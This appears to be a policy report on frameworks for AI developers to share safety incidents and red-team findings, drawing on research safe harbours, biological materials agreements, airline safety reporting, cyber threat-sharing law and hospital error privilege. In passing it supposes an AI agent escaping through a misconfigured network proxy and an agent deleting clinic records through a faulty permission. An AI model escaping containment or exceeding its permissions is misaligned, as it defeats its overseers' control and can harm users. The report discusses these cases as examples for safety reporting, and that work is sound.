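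In January 2026 HackerOne offered companies a separate safe harbour for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, exempts them from conflicting terms of service and, if asked, helps show others that they acted in good faith. Researchers must avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. Withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a model to build a competing product, may not count as good-faith research. A developer's staff who test a competitor's model would need to keep that work well separated from their own model training.

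HackerOne's AI safe harbour is optional, unlike its default wording for ordinary software. When HackerOne (2026) announced it, the company named Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers but did not say whether any of them had adopted it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major model developer that offered outside testers comprehensive protection. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own programmes on tighter terms. OpenAI selects its outside red-teamers itself, and Anthropic requires researchers to notify it before they disclose a vulnerability to anyone else.

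### People the promise cannot bind

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a researcher finds an attack on company A's model and tries it on company B's, A's safe harbour gives no protection against B. If both companies have adopted the same text, the researcher is protected against both under one set of rules, and nobody has had to negotiate. Shared wording is most useful for attacks that work on many models.

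GitHub may give another affected company the substance of a researcher's report, without identifying the researcher, but only after telling the researcher and getting the company's commitment not to sue. AI developers could include the same condition in a sharing agreement, so that outside testers would keep their protection when one developer warns another.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not pass reports on by default. A researcher who found the same flaw in several models therefore had to report it to each developer separately, often on a different form. The team built a tool that can send one standard report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once.

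Legislation could protect researchers from more people than a company's promise can, but developers don't have to wait for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they publish explicit permission for testing, a place to send reports and a promise not to retaliate. Developers could make similar promises to one another, such as a promise not to sue a company merely for receiving a safety report and acting on it.

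### The biological materials agreement

Biologists often need materials that another laboratory has made, such as cell lines or genetically altered mice. Before sending them, a university usually wants a contract that settles who owns the material, what the recipient may do with it and who pays if something goes wrong. Negotiating these terms separately for each transfer delayed research.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led an effort to write a common contract for transferring biological materials. NIH's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995) explains that, after considering public comments, NIH issued the final text for public and non-profit organisations on 8 March 1995, along with a letter for recording individual transfers. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the Association of University Technology Managers (AUTM) keeps the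 signed agreements and a list of the institutions that have joined.

An institution signs the master agreement once. For each transfer, the two scientists complete the one-page *UBMTA Implementing Letter*, which names them, their institutions and the material. They agree to follow the 1995 terms, and the recipient's side certifies that its institution has signed an unmodified copy of the master agreement. If the recipient scientist has no authority to certify this, a university official also signs.

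The letter serves the same purpose as a confirmation in an ISDA contract, but the biological agreement has no schedule in which the parties can change the general terms. If 50 universities sign the agreement, any two of them can exchange material with one letter without negotiating standard terms, and a scientist can do most of the paperwork.

*The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995) allows the recipient to use the material only for teaching and academic research. The provider keeps ownership of the original material and its unmodified descendants, while the recipient owns new substances it creates with them. The recipient may apply for patents but must notify the provider if an application claims a modified version of the material. The recipient can't pass the material to another laboratory without the provider's consent, and it accepts most of the liability for how it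 uses the material. The provider can't use the agreement to prevent or delay publication of the results.

The agreement did not end negotiation, partly because it covers only transfers between non-profit institutions. A university that wants material from a company needs another contract. So does a provider that wants a share of future profits or control over modified versions of its material, because the letter requires an unmodified copy of the agreement. Universities that hope to earn money from patents have a reason to want such terms.

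Many transfers also don't need the full agreement. AUTM's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* explains that NIH recommends a simpler letter for most materials and that the longer agreement is useful when patents may be involved. Institutions that have not signed the longer agreement can use AUTM's templates, which are complete contracts based on the same terms. Biologists therefore have several standard forms for different levels of risk.

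AI developers could use a similar letter, in which a safety researcher names the attack, the recipient and any special limits. The terms about physical control, such as those that let a university ask for leftover cells to be destroyed, would transfer less well because engineers can't forget an attack they have read about.

### The US government's AI consortium

AI developers have already signed a common research agreement with the US government. The standards agency NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 to develop ways of measuring and testing AI. The first members, named by the Commerce Department in February 2024, included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership grew from about 200 organisations to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

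Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a type of contract that US government laboratories use for joint work with outside organisations. The Stevenson-Wydler Act, which authorises these contracts, forbids the government from disclosing trade secrets it receives from a partner under them. It also allows an agency to withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years. A private agreement between developers can't create this protection from public-records requests.

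NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain that a consortium member's contract must name every employee who contributes, even informally or for a short time. New team members must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. This creates a clear record of who had access, but it would be too slow during an incident, when a company might need to bring in a dozen engineers within an hour. A sharing agreement could instead require each company to keep its own list and produce it on request.

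The rules on publicity are just as strict. The amended contract limits members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed paragraph and requires them to send NIST any opinion article or similar piece for clearance. They may freely repost NIST's own announcements. These rules prevent companies from implying that the government endorses their products, but they leave outsiders with little information. FedScoop reported that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. The size of the membership therefore shows that rival developers will sign a common text, but not how much they share afterwards.

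Changing the terms also takes work. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus towards measurement and innovation, and required every existing member to sign an amendment. Two months later it was still telling members how to get misspelt names and other errors in their drafts corrected. ISDA's protocols avoid much of this work because firms adopt one published amendment instead of each receiving their own.

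### Choosing what to publish

An open licence suits safety material that would do little harm even if everyone had it and ignored its conditions. Test sets are often suitable. For example, a developer could publish questions that check whether a model helps with fraud, and rivals could run them the same day. The main drawback is that the questions may end up in training data, which would make a good score less meaningful, so the developer might keep some of them private. Dangerous questions would also have to stay private.

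A permissive licence also suits software that detects attacks or monitors agents, and engineers already know how to use one. Attackers can study published software for weaknesses, so a developer might release the general tool but keep its exact settings secret. Copyleft would add little, for the reason already given, and might discourage companies from building the tool into their own products.

A developer can publish incident summaries, but it should first remove trade secrets, personal details and instructions for repeating the attack, because it can't rely on later users to respect licence conditions. For example, it could report that an agent escaped through a badly configured network proxy, and explain how to find and fix the fault, without naming the customer or describing the unreleased model. A permissive licence would let others translate the summary or add it to a database.

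Developers should share a working attack only under a signed agreement while any important model remains vulnerable to it, because criminals won't obey a licence that forbids misuse. Once developers have fixed the weakness, they may be able to publish the attack, but one company's fix doesn't protect the others, so they should agree on a publication date. They should never use an open licence for information that would help someone make a biological weapon, because fixing a model does not make that information harmless.

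User records should stay private for a different reason. They describe people with legal rights that a developer can't waive by attaching a licence. Removing names may not be enough, since a long conversation can identify its author. Microsoft's agreement bans recipients from trying to identify people in anonymised data, but this protects users only if the provider knows who has the data and can enforce the ban.

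## Airline safety reports shared under standard memoranda

Airline safety reports also describe identifiable people, and a pilot who admits a mistake could lose a licence or a job. US airlines still pool these reports with direct competitors. Their employees can report to NASA, or to their own airline under a standard memorandum that the regulator also signs. A research organisation then combines records from many airlines and looks for shared hazards.

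### Reports to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

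The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA does not punish pilots or investigate crashes. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports. It received an average of about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. Anyone in aviation can report. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports, and the rest came from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others.

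NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency protects people who file reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database.

NASA has no power to fix hazards, so it alerts those who can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. NASA has issued more than 8,150 of these alerts.

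The FAA may not ask NASA who sent a report, and NASA may not tell it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
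- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The strip that NASA returns carries a date stamp, so the reporter can use it to prove that they met the deadline.

### The memorandum between airline, union and regulator

NASA removes the names from its reports, so an airline can't use them to retrain a particular crew. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) makes such retraining possible by letting a small committee know who reported. Each airline signs a memorandum with the FAA and usually a union, with separate memoranda for groups such as pilots and mechanics. By January 2009, 73 airlines had signed 172 memoranda, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

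The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) includes a template memorandum. An airline fills in its name and the size of its fleet and workforce, and the FAA rejects any memorandum that departs from the template's terms. Universities accept a similar restriction when they sign the biological materials agreement.

The programme accepts safety reports from covered employees about events at work, but it excludes intentional violations and reckless conduct, which the FAA defines as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". It also excludes crimes, drug or alcohol offences, and deliberate falsification. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule in an emergency may still qualify. The committee may reject a report if the same person has repeated a mistake that the programme already dealt with. It can consider whether a report was late, unless the report is the only evidence that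 the event happened.

The committee has a manager from the airline, an employee representative where there is a union, and an FAA inspector. It decides by consensus, meaning each member can accept the decision even if they would have preferred another. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report, and therefore whether the person who filed it receives protection.

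When the committee accepts a report, the FAA promises to take no action against the employee who sent it. The employee must complete any training or other correction the committee requires, or the committee will exclude the report after all. The airline can't use an accepted report to start or support disciplinary action, but it can discipline the employee based on information it obtained independently. The committee may also recommend changes to the airline's procedures. The airline can refuse, but the programme's database must record why.

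An employee whose report the committee rejects may keep some protection. If the case involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA and the airline can use everything in the report. In other cases, the FAA can use only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to begin its own investigation. A contract between AI developers could include a similar rule, so that if a company reported an incident it wrongly thought qualified, others could not use the full report against the company.

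Any party can leave the programme at any time and for any reason. Pending reports stay under the old terms until the committee has dealt with them, so an employee who has already reported does not lose protection because the airline or union leaves.

### Pooling data through a neutral operator

Each airline keeps its own ASAP reports, so it may see only part of a wider problem. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine these reports. Seven airlines signed at the start. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

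The MITRE Corporation, which runs a research centre for the FAA, holds the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) explains the arrangement. Each participant signs a memorandum with MITRE on how it may collect, store, use and pass on the data. Airlines remove crew and company names before submitting data. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis. Airlines can compare their own record with a combined figure for the industry but can't look up a competitor's.

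By January 2013 ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 ASAP reports and to flight recorder data from over 9 million flights. Its confidential data covered airlines that flew 95 per cent of US commercial airline operations. However, the FAA did not let its safety inspectors use this data to oversee airlines, because it wanted airlines to stay willing to contribute. In a survey, 74 per cent of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS said that access to national trends would improve their oversight.

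One early study began with reports that false or excessive terrain warnings had increased in Northern California. Pilots who hear many false warnings may be slower to react to a real one. Analysts used what they learned in Northern California to find other places with the same problem.

A later study gives a clearer example of a hazard that an airline could not have found from its own records alone. In 2015 participants agreed to let ASIAS combine different records of the same flight. According to ASIAS, this made possible a 2021 study of abnormalities in instrument landing systems, whose radio beams guide aircraft to the runway. The FAA then issued a safety alert to airlines.

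### What the law added

The FAA signs the ASAP memorandum and can promise in it not to punish employees who report, because the FAA is the body that would otherwise punish them. A contract among airlines could not waive those penalties. Employers that sign the memorandum also accept limits on what they may do with a report, and the parties to the agreements with MITRE accept limits on how they may use the pooled data.

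The memoranda don't bind outsiders who ask the government for safety records, so Congress passed a law allowing the FAA to protect voluntarily submitted safety information from public disclosure. The FAA used that law to cover ASAP reports. This protection is narrower than a privilege, which would keep a report out of a lawsuit. For reports to NASA, a federal regulation makes the FAA's promise not to use them for enforcement binding, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

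In 2018 Congress also required ASAP committees to presume that a report qualifies until they have a reason to reject it. Under the same law, a rejected report loses its protection from public disclosure, so employees can't be certain of that protection when they file, although the presumption makes it more likely.

### Disputes over discipline

These laws did not prevent the programme's worst breakdown, which concerned what employers could do to pilots. Delta's pilots left ASAP in December 2006, followed by pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways. American had taken part for 14 years, and other airlines had copied its programme.

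The pilots' union at American Airlines said the company was disciplining captains for inadvertent mistakes, and wanted stronger protection in the agreement. The company wanted to keep the existing terms and said the union had refused to extend them, NBC DFW reported. Pilots and airlines disagreed about whether a company could discipline someone for a reported event if it had learned of the event independently. Many pilots also regarded extra simulator training as a punishment.

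American Airlines' safety reporting programme ended in October 2008 during contract negotiations, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008). The airline and union restored it five months later. Delta's pilots had rejoined their own programme in January 2009 at the FAA's urging, after two years away. The FAA's 2020 rules still allow a company to discipline employees using independent evidence, so the same dispute could happen again.

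The inspector general worried, by contrast, that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for ASAP protection, and the committee accepted the case. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the same airline and later gave it confidential information about a complaint over the decision.

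The inspector general argued that ASAP should exclude accidents because the authorities investigate them anyway, but the FAA's 2020 template still does not list them as an exclusion. The inspector general also complained that committees struggled to interpret the phrase "intentional disregard for safety". The FAA addressed this by replacing the phrase with separate definitions of intentional and reckless conduct.

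### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that pilots had already filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport in less than five years. It also found 15,214 events in ASIAS data between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

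PSA and the FAA's air traffic organisation both reviewed safety data, but neither identified the risk of a collision there. ASIAS had identified some risk farther along the river. The collision alarms it was using did not reveal the pattern closer to the airport, because the strongest alarms do not sound at low altitude. ASIAS also had access to radar data on how close aircraft came to each other, but nobody there was actively monitoring it.

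Limited access to data was part of the problem. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and PSA did not have the radar data. PSA also waited three to six months for the data it submitted to appear in ASIAS. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures once it found out. The NTSB recommended that the FAA create a public database of close encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in them.

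More sharing would not have been enough, however. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the helicopter route where the collision later happened, but the FAA did not act. AI developers could have the same problem if they send reports to a central body where nobody is responsible for acting on them.

It is also hard to show that reporting has made flying safer. A joint government and industry team announced in 2007 that the fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation had fallen by 83 per cent. ASIAS cannot have caused that fall because it began the same year. The older reporting programmes may have contributed, but so may better equipment and training. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

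Counting reports does not settle the question either. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but it doesn't know whether these are more than half of all such events or a small fraction. A fall in reports could mean that pilots are making fewer mistakes or reporting fewer of them. The inspector general found in 2009 that airlines were reporting the same problems and proposed solutions quarter after quarter.

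The best evidence for these programmes is therefore the specific hazards that people found and fixed through them. These cases support sharing warnings, but they do not show how many accidents a given number of reports prevents.

### Differences between airlines and AI developers

SAFE, an AI incident exchange proposed in 2026, takes aviation as its model, but AI developers lack several things that made sharing easier for airlines. The FAA has regulated US airlines and their pilots for decades and can offer them protection in return for reports. AI developers answer to various authorities in different countries, none of which can waive the others' penalties. AI engineers would also need a different incentive to report, since they have no personal licence to protect, which is part of why pilots report, and may worry more about harming their company.

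Airlines also fly many of the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so one crew's warning about a runway or a faulty instrument can apply directly to crews at other airlines. Each AI developer, by contrast, builds its own models and much of its own software, so a fault in one company's test environment may not exist at another, although attacks often work on several models.

Airlines also had an advantage over AI developers in describing events, because everyone in aviation understands what it means to leave an assigned altitude. Even so, airlines categorised their ASAP reports inconsistently, and MITRE had to convert them to a common set of terms. The NTSB found that aviation still had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close. AI developers would need to agree on far more basic definitions before they could count incidents across companies.

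Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects airlines. A report from one of 45 airlines could have come from many of them, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and their engineers could often guess whose model a detailed report described. A neutral operator could leave out the revealing details, but another developer may need them to find the same fault. For detailed reports, developers would have to rely more on contractual limits on use than on anonymity.

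## Cyber threat sharing and the law that protects it

Banks warn each other about cyberattacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects threat information from firms in one industry and passes it to the other firms. The banks use both anonymity and contractual limits when they share. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged US industries to set up such centres, and the financial sector opened its own, FS-ISAC, in 1999. In 2015 Congress passed a law to protect companies that share such information. The decade since then shows how much sharing legal protection can produce without other incentives.

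### How a bank reports an attack

FS-ISAC is a non-profit funded by membership fees. A bank signs one membership agreement with FS-ISAC instead of a contract with every other member. The bank promises to keep what it receives confidential and to follow FS-ISAC's rules on passing it on.

Suppose an employee at one bank opens an email attachment that contains new malware. The bank's analysts can send the centre the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and the address of the server that the malware contacts. They can leave out the bank's name. The centre forwards the warning to other banks, which can block both addresses and search their systems for the file.

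Recipients lose less from anonymity in cyber threat sharing than they would with detailed AI incident reports, because a malicious address is just as useful without the victim's name.

The sender also chooses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Each label sets how far a message may travel:

| Label | Who may see the message |
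|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it from the sender |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient that wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force of their own, but a membership agreement can require members to follow them.

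The labels also don't limit how a recipient may use the information. An AI developer that received a rival's red-team finding marked red could keep it within a small team and still use it to plan a competing product. Developers would therefore need a permitted-use clause as well as labels.

### Antitrust letters for individual schemes

Members of an ISAC often compete with one another, so their lawyers worried about antitrust. The US Justice Department first addressed this one scheme at a time, through business review letters. Baer, who headed the department's Antitrust Division in 2014, explained the procedure at a press briefing. An organisation describes its plan, and the division states in writing whether it intends to challenge it.

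In October 2000 the division sent such a letter to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry. EPRI wanted power companies to exchange information about threats to their computer systems, and it planned to bar discussion of prices, purchasing and future products. The division said it did not intend to act against the plan.

In October 2014, the Department of Justice sent a second letter, this one to CyberPoint, a company that wanted to run a sharing platform called TruSTAR (True Security Through Anonymous Reporting). The department described TruSTAR as a way for members to share data about threats and incidents and develop fixes together, and said it would not challenge the platform. Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) still advised trade associations to review any proposed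 exchange for antitrust risk.

A business review letter covers only the plan that the organisation described, and it can't stop a private company from suing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the review process often takes months, which makes it unsuitable for researchers who need to discuss a new attack today. A group of AI developers could reasonably request a letter for a permanent exchange with fixed rules, but not for each call between researchers.

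### The 2014 statement

In April 2014, six months before the TruSTAR letter, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement for all industries. They had found that some companies hesitated to share threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies responded that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

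The agencies reasoned that threat information is usually very technical and differs from information about prices, output or business plans. They assess an exchange by asking whether it would make companies more able or more willing to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. Telling a competitor which address is sending malware is unlikely to have any of these effects.

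The statement covered far more companies than a business review letter could, but it described only how two federal agencies would enforce the law. Private plaintiffs could still bring antitrust claims, and so could people suing under state law. Congress acted 20 months later.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mainly covers "cyber threat indicators", which include malicious addresses, software weaknesses and methods of defeating security controls. It also covers defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a known attack. Its protections differ depending on whether a company shares with another company or with the government.

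| Subject | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange indicators and help each other with threats | No protection for price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging competitive plans |
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that follows the Act | Victims can still sue over the breach itself |
| Privilege | Sending information to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection | Does not apply when companies share only with each other |
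| Public records | Agencies can't release the information in response to public-records requests | Does not keep the company's own documents out of a lawsuit |
| Regulation | Regulators can't use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities | They may use it when writing cybersecurity rules |

The Act's protections apply only if a company meets certain conditions (Mayer Brown, 2025). It must share for a cybersecurity purpose and, before sharing, remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also protect what it receives against unauthorised access. To get liability protection for sending indicators to the federal government, it generally has to use the channel that the Act set up.

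The Act also supports contracts between companies. A recipient must obey any lawful restriction the sender puts on sharing or using an indicator. Companies do not have to share. Receiving a warning does not create a new duty to act on it, so it is less risky for a company to receive a report. But the Act does not create a new privilege for reports, so a plaintiff who sues on other grounds can still try to obtain them through discovery.

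AI developers can't be sure that the Act covers their safety incidents. If criminals attack a developer's servers, the addresses they use are clearly threat indicators. A prompt that gets past a model's filters could also qualify if a court regards the filters as a security control. A model that gives dangerous biological advice to an ordinary user probably doesn't threaten any computer system, so a report about it probably wouldn't qualify.

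Specialists disagree about how much the existing definitions can cover. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the definitions covered much of what AI requires, but he still wanted Congress to add terms such as distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A Just Security article supporting a 2026 bill modelled on the Act argues that the Act doesn't cover the current risks. A cautious company lawyer may give a researcher who wants to share information the same answer under either view, because a good argument that the law applies is less useful than a clear rule.

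### Expiry and renewal

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* records that Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for four days. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 that applied retroactively to the first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

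DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that another temporary measure had extended the Act to 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend it again.

Members of both parties and the Trump administration support a long-term renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute is largely unrelated to sharing cyber threat information, but it has left companies unsure from one funding deadline to the next whether the protections will last. If AI developers relied on a similar law, their contract would need to specify what happens to sharing when the law expires.

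The lapses also offer a rough test of how much companies depended on the Act. Sharing before the first expiry remained protected, but companies had no such assurance for new sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting.

His account suggests that companies with established habits and contracts will keep sharing for a while without guaranteed legal protection. But it is weak evidence about a permanent repeal, because the first lapse lasted only six weeks and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively, as it later did. Daniel also gave only his impression, without figures.

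### The government's automated exchange

ISACs are mostly private and their members' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily see who contributes. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free programme that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in 2016. The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to provide a channel for receiving threat information. It also required inspectors general to review how agencies shared such information.

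AIS lets computers exchange indicators automatically. Private companies join by accepting standard terms of use, while federal agencies sign a common agreement. A third group signs a cooperative research agreement, the type of contract NIST uses for its AI consortium. CISA removes the source's identity from indicators and distributes them according to their Traffic Light Protocol labels. Sharing through AIS has also been legally protected.

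Many organisations joined CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme to receive indicators, but very few sent any. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018.

DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the later figures. The number of participants fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the number of indicators rose and fell sharply:

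| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

A few participants caused the largest swings in the number of indicators shared. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. In 2024 a cybersecurity platform joined and began forwarding indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the federal collection. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

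Even the 10.3 million figure overstates how much new information AIS distributed. It adds together the public and federal collections, and the platform put more than 4 million indicators in each. Many of these were probably counted twice.

In the 2020 review, 11 of 17 participants also told the inspector general that indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and 5 called the programme effective or helpful. A bank that receives an address without an explanation may not know whether it belongs to an attacker or to a legitimate service that an attacker briefly used. If the bank blocks a legitimate service's address, its customers could lose access to something they need.

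The later review heard from more satisfied users, but only 10 of the 135 participants it contacted replied. The US Treasury's security centre complained instead that information from CISA sometimes arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

Poor management explains some of the decline. CISA had no staff dedicated to AIS in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 the programme's manager spent only a fifth of her time on it. A 2024 inspector general's report found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations to supply data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. AIS might have done better with more staff and more useful indicators.

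GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) is more favourable to the Act as a whole. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Act had helped federal agencies and outside organisations share threat information. It credited the Act with new sharing tools and noted that agencies had met the Act's privacy requirements. These achievements don't show how many companies sent useful warnings because the law protected them.

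### Free-riding

Each participant in an exchange gains from other members' reports but has to do the work of preparing its own. A company can therefore do best by receiving warnings and sending none, which economists call free-riding. If every company does this, nobody receives a warning, even though all would be better off sharing.

Suppose an exchange has *n* members, and a report is worth *b* to each member other than the sender. The sender gains *g* from sending it, perhaps because others reply with useful advice. It pays *p* in staff time and embarrassment, and *l* in legal costs and risk. The report benefits the group as a whole if

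*g* + (*n* − 1)*b* > *p* + *l*,

but a company that considers only its own interests will send it only if

*g* > *p* + *l*.

Perfect legal protection would reduce *l* to zero. It would change the company's decision only if *g* was greater than *p* but no greater than *p* + *l*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has 100 members and a report is worth $1,000 to each recipient, or $99,000 in total. The sender faces $2,000 in preparation costs and $3,000 in legal costs. If it gains $4,000 from sharing, it will stay silent without legal protection, but will send the report once protection cuts its costs from $5,000 to $2,000. If it gains nothing, it will stay silent even with protection, because it would still have to pay the preparation costs.

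The AIS figures match what this model would predict if most participants gained little from sending reports. But participants can also send nothing for reasons other than free-riding. A small company may never discover an attack that others don't already know about, and some participants had technical trouble sending files. The figures also exclude anything that participants shared by email or through an ISAC. Nobody can measure how much free-riding occurred without knowing how many useful indicators each participant withheld.

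Federal agencies help to separate legal risk from other obstacles to sharing, because they don't compete for customers or face antitrust liability. The White House also told them to take part, but the number of federal participants fell from 52 in 2020 to 18 in 2024. Removing legal risk would not have solved the two problems that CISA officials described. Some agencies were reluctant to spend resources preparing information for others, and some said they could not produce anything new that others would value.

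The Justice Department reported in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust problems, almost ten years after Congress had exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Some of their lawyers may not know the law well or may doubt that a particular exchange qualifies. Others may find antitrust a convenient reason to refuse. Some companies also feared that cooperating with law enforcement would harm their business or bring trouble with regulators.

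The Act probably helped companies that already wanted to share, since their lawyers could point to a statute instead of predicting how a court would rule. An antitrust exemption could help AI developers in the same way, but it would do little for a developer that expects to lose customers by admitting a failure.

### Making members contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance addresses free-riding by requiring members to contribute intelligence in order to receive it, so *g* in the model includes continued access to everyone else's reports. The threat of exclusion works only if those reports are valuable, and a new exchange has few to offer.

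Contribution rules that count reports can also reward the wrong ones. A member could meet a minimum number by sending thousands of malicious addresses that everyone already blocks. An AI developer could meet a similar minimum with jailbreaks copied from public websites, while not reporting an agent that escaped.

Another option is to reduce the work of reporting. The platform that joined AIS in 2024 supplied millions of indicators because it forwarded what its customers contributed, without anyone having to write a report for CISA. AI developers could similarly automate the exchange of attack prompts. Reports of serious incidents would be harder to automate, because engineers have to investigate the cause and lawyers will want to read the explanation.

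Anonymity makes contribution rules harder to enforce because members can't see who never sends a report. The operator of an exchange could solve this by privately recording each member's contributions, but members would then have to trust the operator with a list of their failures.

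## Hospital error reports and the fear of being sued

A doctor's written account of how an error killed a patient may be the best evidence in a lawsuit against the hospital. In 2005 Congress gave US hospitals a privilege that keeps error reports out of lawsuits if they send the reports to approved outside organisations. AI developers have no such privilege, and new laws require them to report some incidents to governments.

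### How a report can hurt its author

Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's appointment records. The developer's engineers trace the deletion to a faulty permission setting and send rival developers a three-page report about it. A month later, the same fault wipes a hospital's medication list, and a patient who gets the wrong drug sues the developer.

The patient's lawyers can demand the three-page report in discovery and read the developer's own explanation of the fault. Without it, they would have to work out the fault from logs and testimony, probably with expensive experts.

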